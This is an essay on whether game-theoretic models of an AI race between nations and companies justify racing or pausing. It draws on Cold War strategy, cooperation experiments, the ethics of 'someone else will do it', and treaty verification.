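According to an account quoted in *Game theory and pre-emptive warfare* (Rule, 2008), Daniel Ellsberg used the same mathematics at RAND to reach the opposite conclusion. If the United States built missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union would have a reason to attack before it lost them. The United States would then have a reason to attack even sooner. Ellsberg therefore argued that building such missiles was irrational.

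In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare defends game theory against Alexander Field, who had concluded that nuclear deterrence worked "not because we are entirely rational" but "because we are human". Zagare argues that we should reject a game-theoretic study if it is inconsistent or doesn't fit the facts, but that the same is true of any other theory. This seems right, and it answers the general objection to game theory, but we still have to check whether a particular model fits AI.

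That step is hard because a payoff has to include everything the player cares about. In the restaurant example, a friend who switches to the expensive dish gains £3 and costs the other friend £10. If each of them cares about the other's loss at least a third as much as their own, the modest dish is the best choice whatever the other orders, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the prices are the same.

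A game-theoretic analysis that counts only the economic and military gains from AI gives advice for a government that cares about nothing else. To advise any other government, an analyst has to include everything that government cares about. Most of the work is then in finding the payoffs, and it is easy to get from them to "race" or "don't race".

### Whose payoffs are they?

Most of the models treat the United States as one player, but Americans want very different things. President Trump opposes any measures to slow AI, while Amodei wants a slower pace. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Casar says Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". In a Pew survey in February 2026, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

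A company isn't a single player either. Someone who buys shares in Anthropic may want different things from an employee who signed the letter about pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine, but doesn't think the industry should be left to regulate itself.

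People of different ages can also disagree about a pause even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a year's pause would cut this to 19 percent, and success would end ageing. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying during the year, so the pause lowers their chance of living to see a good outcome from 80 to 77 percent. A 30-year-old has about a 0.2 percent chance of dying that year, so the pause raises their chance from 80 to 81 percent. An old leader who considered only his own survival would reject a pause that most of his citizens should want, though he may well care about his grandchildren too.

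Sometimes a country has no consistent ranking at all. Imagine three equally large groups of voters:

| What the group believes | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning matters most | Race | Waiting periods | Ban |
| Caution matters most, but a ban goes too far | Waiting periods | Ban | Race |
| Half-measures lose the lead and leave the danger | Ban | Race | Waiting periods |

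A country's voters could be split so that one majority prefers racing to waiting periods, another prefers waiting periods to a ban, and a third prefers a ban to racing. Whoever decides the order of the votes can then get any of the three results. So the country has no single payoff to use in a game, even though every voter has a clear opinion.

Treating a country as a single player can be reasonable, since one person sometimes does decide for the whole country and nearly everyone in it wants to survive. Game theorists can also model voters, companies and officials as separate players. Such a model would help to predict what the United States will do, but it wouldn't show that a senator or an engineer ought to help.

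### When there are two equilibria

In a Stag Hunt, both players holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both players racing. Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing between equilibria, but they don't agree on one.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described two such rules in a 1988 book. Under payoff dominance, players should choose the equilibrium that they all prefer. Under risk dominance, they should choose the one that is the safer bet when they have no idea what the other will do. In the earlier model of winning, losing and doom, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the chance of doom is 20 percent, a player needs to be 44 percent sure that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. A player with no idea what its rival will do would put that probability at 50 percent, so both rules favour pausing. If the chance of doom is 11 percent, the player needs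 to be 90 percent sure, so risk dominance favours building, though payoff dominance still favours pausing. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, looked outside the mathematics for the answer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. The payoffs don't favour that booth, but people expect others to think of it.

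Schelling later used this idea to explain why limits in war tend to be simple. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. By this reasoning, "no AI system designs its successor without people" is a more promising shared limit than a 60-day wait, because someone will want to shorten the wait to 45 days. However, a simple limit may also be harder to inspect.

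The good equilibrium gets harder to reach as the number of players grows. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose a number from 1 to 7. Each student earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but earned less by choosing above it. They would all have earned the most if everyone had chosen 7. After ten rounds, most were choosing 1. When the experimenters put students in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7. Two governments may therefore be able to reach a good equilibrium that a dozen AI companies can't reach unless the governments impose binding rules on them.

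### Can the players change the game?

The conclusion that racing is best in a given game applies only while nobody can change the game. Karpf thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Fines, inspections and liability rules change the game by changing its payoffs.

Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional agreement can help. Suppose the two friends in the restaurant can each give the waiter a note: "Bring us both the modest dish, but only if my friend has handed in the same note." If both do, each gets 5. If only one does, they order as before and each gets −2. So neither friend can end up worse off by handing in the note. The agreement works because the waiter brings the food, so neither friend can change the order afterwards.

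Treaties often take effect only after certain countries have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named countries. Until then, the treaty doesn't require any country to give up testing while a rival on the list stays out. But any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect, and 30 years later it still hasn't. A conditional pause on AI would need a shorter list of required countries, as well as inspectors and penalties to enforce the pause.

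Much of Schelling's work was about changing games in this way. He imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to. The remedy is to make waiting less dangerous. For nuclear weapons, that meant protecting missiles so that a country could still strike back after an attack. It also meant better communication, and Schelling was one of several people who suggested the direct line between Washington and Moscow that opened in 1963.

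Better security at AI companies might have a similar effect, if a country could trust that nobody would steal its models during a pause. It wouldn't help much against a rival that built superintelligence on its own.

One company might also change the game without a law if Amodei is right that good practices help it recruit and that rivals then copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for staying in front.

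A developer or government can also try to change the game. Whoever expects to win the current one will resist, so we should expect this to be difficult, but that doesn't show it would fail. Anyone who argues "it's a Prisoner's Dilemma, so race" has left out this option.

### Talking a race into existence

In a Stag Hunt, it matters what each side thinks the other believes. Suppose two governments would each keep to a pause if the other did, but each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is determined to race regardless. Each can then be at most 70 percent sure that the other will pause. At a 20 percent chance of doom, each needs to be only 44 percent sure to choose the pause, so a pause is possible. If speeches about ruling the world raise the 30 percent to 60, neither can be more than 40 percent sure, and both race even though neither was determined to.

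Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examine this danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They look for descriptions that encourage cooperation, but acknowledge that talk of a race had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

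CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argues that people who see AI development as an arms race misjudge the risks and create new ones. It opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Arthur Holland Michel (2023), writing for the think tank Chatham House, lists "AI development is a race among states" as one of four assumptions that policymakers should question. He warns that the further an assumption is from the facts, the more likely policies based on it are to do harm. An essay on the AI Now Institute's site, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, adds that fear of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

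The United States clearly misjudged a race during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and some forecasts were for hundreds of Soviet missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States had begun a large missile build-up of its own.

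Predictions about what rivals will do can also change quickly. In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if companies in democracies all slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he wrote that companies must slow down. He still wants to keep America's lead, so the two positions don't flatly contradict each other. But anyone who ruled out slowing down in January would have missed an option he was recommending eight months later.

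The best reply is that talk makes no difference in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and that a government would be foolish to ignore a rival that really is racing. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to describe a rival's conduct accurately, including any sign that it would accept a pause.

### How do people play these games?

Experiments give some evidence that the description of a game affects how people play it. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross told some Stanford students they were playing the "Community Game" and others they were playing the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were identical. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game.

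People also cooperate much more often than the standard theory predicts for selfish players. David Sally's 1995 review of experiments from 1958 to 1992 found an average cooperation rate of about 47 percent. The rate rose by more than 40 percentage points when players could talk face to face beforehand, even though their promises weren't binding. Large prizes don't eliminate cooperation either. Martijn van den Assem and colleagues (2012) found that 53 percent of contestants cooperated on the British television show *Golden Balls*, where pairs played a close variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma for an average of more than $20,000.

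In Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, the political theorist Sonja Amadae argues that people invented game theory and now mistake it for a law of nature, which makes the belief that there is no alternative self-fulfilling. She says that when she teaches the Prisoner's Dilemma in Finland, her students "just cooperate", though this is only an anecdote. One reader objected that game theory shows how much players gain when they can trust one another, and doesn't recommend selfishness. The reader is right about the mathematics, so Amadae's criticism applies better to people who assume selfish payoffs without checking.

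She suggests a useful test, which is to ask whether you would cooperate if the other player already had. Someone who would is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the monetary payoffs are. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested this with Princeton students in 1992. When the students knew that the other player had defected, 3 percent cooperated. When they knew that the other player had cooperated, 16 percent did. When they didn't know, 37 percent did. This is odd, because the other player must have done one or the other. Some students apparently cooperated only while the result still seemed open. In a 1999 experiment by Nahoko Hayashi and colleagues, about 60 percent of American players returned cooperation, so the share who do depends a lot on the setting.

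We can't learn much from these experiments about how China or OpenAI would behave. The players were mostly students, they risked small sums, and they answered to nobody. A president who wrongly trusts a rival puts other people's lives at risk. States and companies are also groups, and a 2003 review by Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups compete more than individuals do in the same games.

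The cooperation rates also aren't high enough to rely on. If each of five developers had an independent 50 percent chance of keeping to a pause, all five would keep to it about 3 percent of the time. The finding about conversation is more useful because it suggests that direct talks may help even before anyone can enforce an agreement.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The action that best serves a player's interests may still be wrong. A factory owner may profit from poisoning a river whatever the other factories do, but that doesn't make it permissible. The two-country models include only the players' payoffs, but about four in five people live outside the United States and China, and they would share the danger without having chosen it.

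Many developers answer with a moral argument of their own, that someone worse will build superintelligence if they don't. Only one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, depends on what others would do. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If he wouldn't, the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety decide his position, rather than competition with China.

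The argument about rivals works only if the rival is both more dangerous and likely to build. Suppose that whoever builds first settles the outcome, and that a careful developer's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe while a careless rival's has a 20 percent chance. By building first, the careful developer reduces the danger only if the rival was otherwise more than 50 percent likely to build. If the careful developer's work also helps the rival, through theft or published methods, that threshold is higher.

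*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in Current Affairs, questions whether the rival is worse. It argues that how a government treats its own people doesn't show whether it threatens others, so we should ask whether China is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. That is a good question, but past behaviour may be a poor guide to what any government would do with a decisive advantage. The concern also applies to AI companies, which Amodei himself ranks as the next tier of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

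Philosophers have long discussed the same excuse. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't.

Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* rejects the excuse in its title outright. For example, a young man who robs an old person isn't blameless just because his friend was determined to do it otherwise. The essay also claims that even consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can't accept the excuse. That claim seems mistaken. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference, which is why these cases are a problem for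 consequentialism.

According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover is a consequentialist about this and accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people claim far too often that their acts make no difference. He imagines 100 bandits who come upon 100 villagers, each with a lunch of 100 beans. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet the villagers go hungry, and each bandit has taken a whole lunch. Glover would hold each bandit responsible for that share.

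Some of the harm in an AI race builds up from small contributions, as in the beans example. Each company that shortens its tests adds a little to the pressure on all the others. The first superintelligence is different, because one builder may be enough to cause the harm and a second might add nothing to it. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) discusses cases where someone contributes to a harm that would have happened anyway, such as walking across a lawn that many other people are ruining. If contributing to a harm is itself a reason against acting, a developer still has that reason when its rivals would cause the harm anyway. Ordinary judgements may be more lenient. The model in *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2023) predicts that people blame someone less when that person would have been easy to replace.

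The strongest defence of working in a harmful industry is MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He argues that taking such a job can be the better choice if you do less harm than your replacement would have done. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill rules out working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

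Schindler's case is a better defense of a safety researcher who joins a company that would exist anyway than of a company that builds the most capable models. The researcher may well do less harm than whoever would otherwise take the job. But Schindler held production back, while a leading AI company speeds up its field, as Amodei admits. Anthropic could still do more good than harm if its influence on other companies' safety outweighs the acceleration. People outside the company can't easily check whether it does, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer being yes.

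People also exaggerate how replaceable they are. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that a replacement leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on. Economists can estimate where such a chain ends. If one researcher refuses to work in AI, the number of researchers employed falls by

D / (D + S)

where D measures how strongly employers' demand for researchers responds to pay and S how strongly the supply does. If the two are equal, one refusal removes half a researcher. If companies will pay almost anything, D is small and the refusal removes very little. "Someone else will do it" is therefore partly true for an engineer at an AI company. It is less true for the head of one of the few companies at the frontier.

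When several developers justify building by arguing that stopping alone would achieve little, each helps make the argument true for the others. In a Stag Hunt, each developer builds because it expects the others to build, although each would stop if the others did. The argument might excuse a developer for continuing to build for now, but hardly for failing to try to arrange a joint stop.

Anatol Rapoport made the broadest moral criticism of strategic reasoning in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He was a mathematician who ran early experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he wasn't hostile to game theory. He objected to nuclear strategists who took a country's aims as given, put numbers on millions of deaths and assigned probabilities to unprecedented wars. He thought this kept them from asking whether the aims or the means were acceptable. He valued the Prisoner's Dilemma because it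 shows that two players can each reason correctly about their own interests and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

A strategist could account for conscience by assigning a large negative payoff to killing people. This works for someone willing to weigh that payoff against others. But some people think it is wrong for a government to gamble with the lives of everyone on Earth for its own advantage, however large the advantage. They would have to exclude that option before analyzing the game.

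### What the models are good for

Models like these are more useful for testing an argument than for replacing one. For example, to model the claim that China would never stop, someone has to decide whether China wants to build regardless of what the United States does, or would build only because it distrusts the United States.

A model can also show which facts are most worth investigating. In Conitzer's game, much depends on whether a second project adds to the danger of the first. Safety researchers could study this question, which politicians rarely raise.

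Models are probably most useful for finding weak points in a proposed agreement. For example, a treaty might end as soon as inspectors report a violation. If they raise a false alarm in 1 percent of months, the treaty has only a 30 percent chance of lasting ten years, even if both sides obey it. If it instead ends only when two independent methods, such as satellite images and a chip register, both report a violation in the same month, the chance rises to 99 percent with the same error rate for each method.

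Requiring both methods to detect a violation makes inspectors miss more real ones. If each method catches 80 percent of violations in a given month, both catch 64 percent. A secret project that ran for three months would still have about a 95 percent chance of discovery, if each month gave inspectors an independent chance to find it. That might be enough to catch a new data centre, but not recursive self-improvement that takes only a few weeks.
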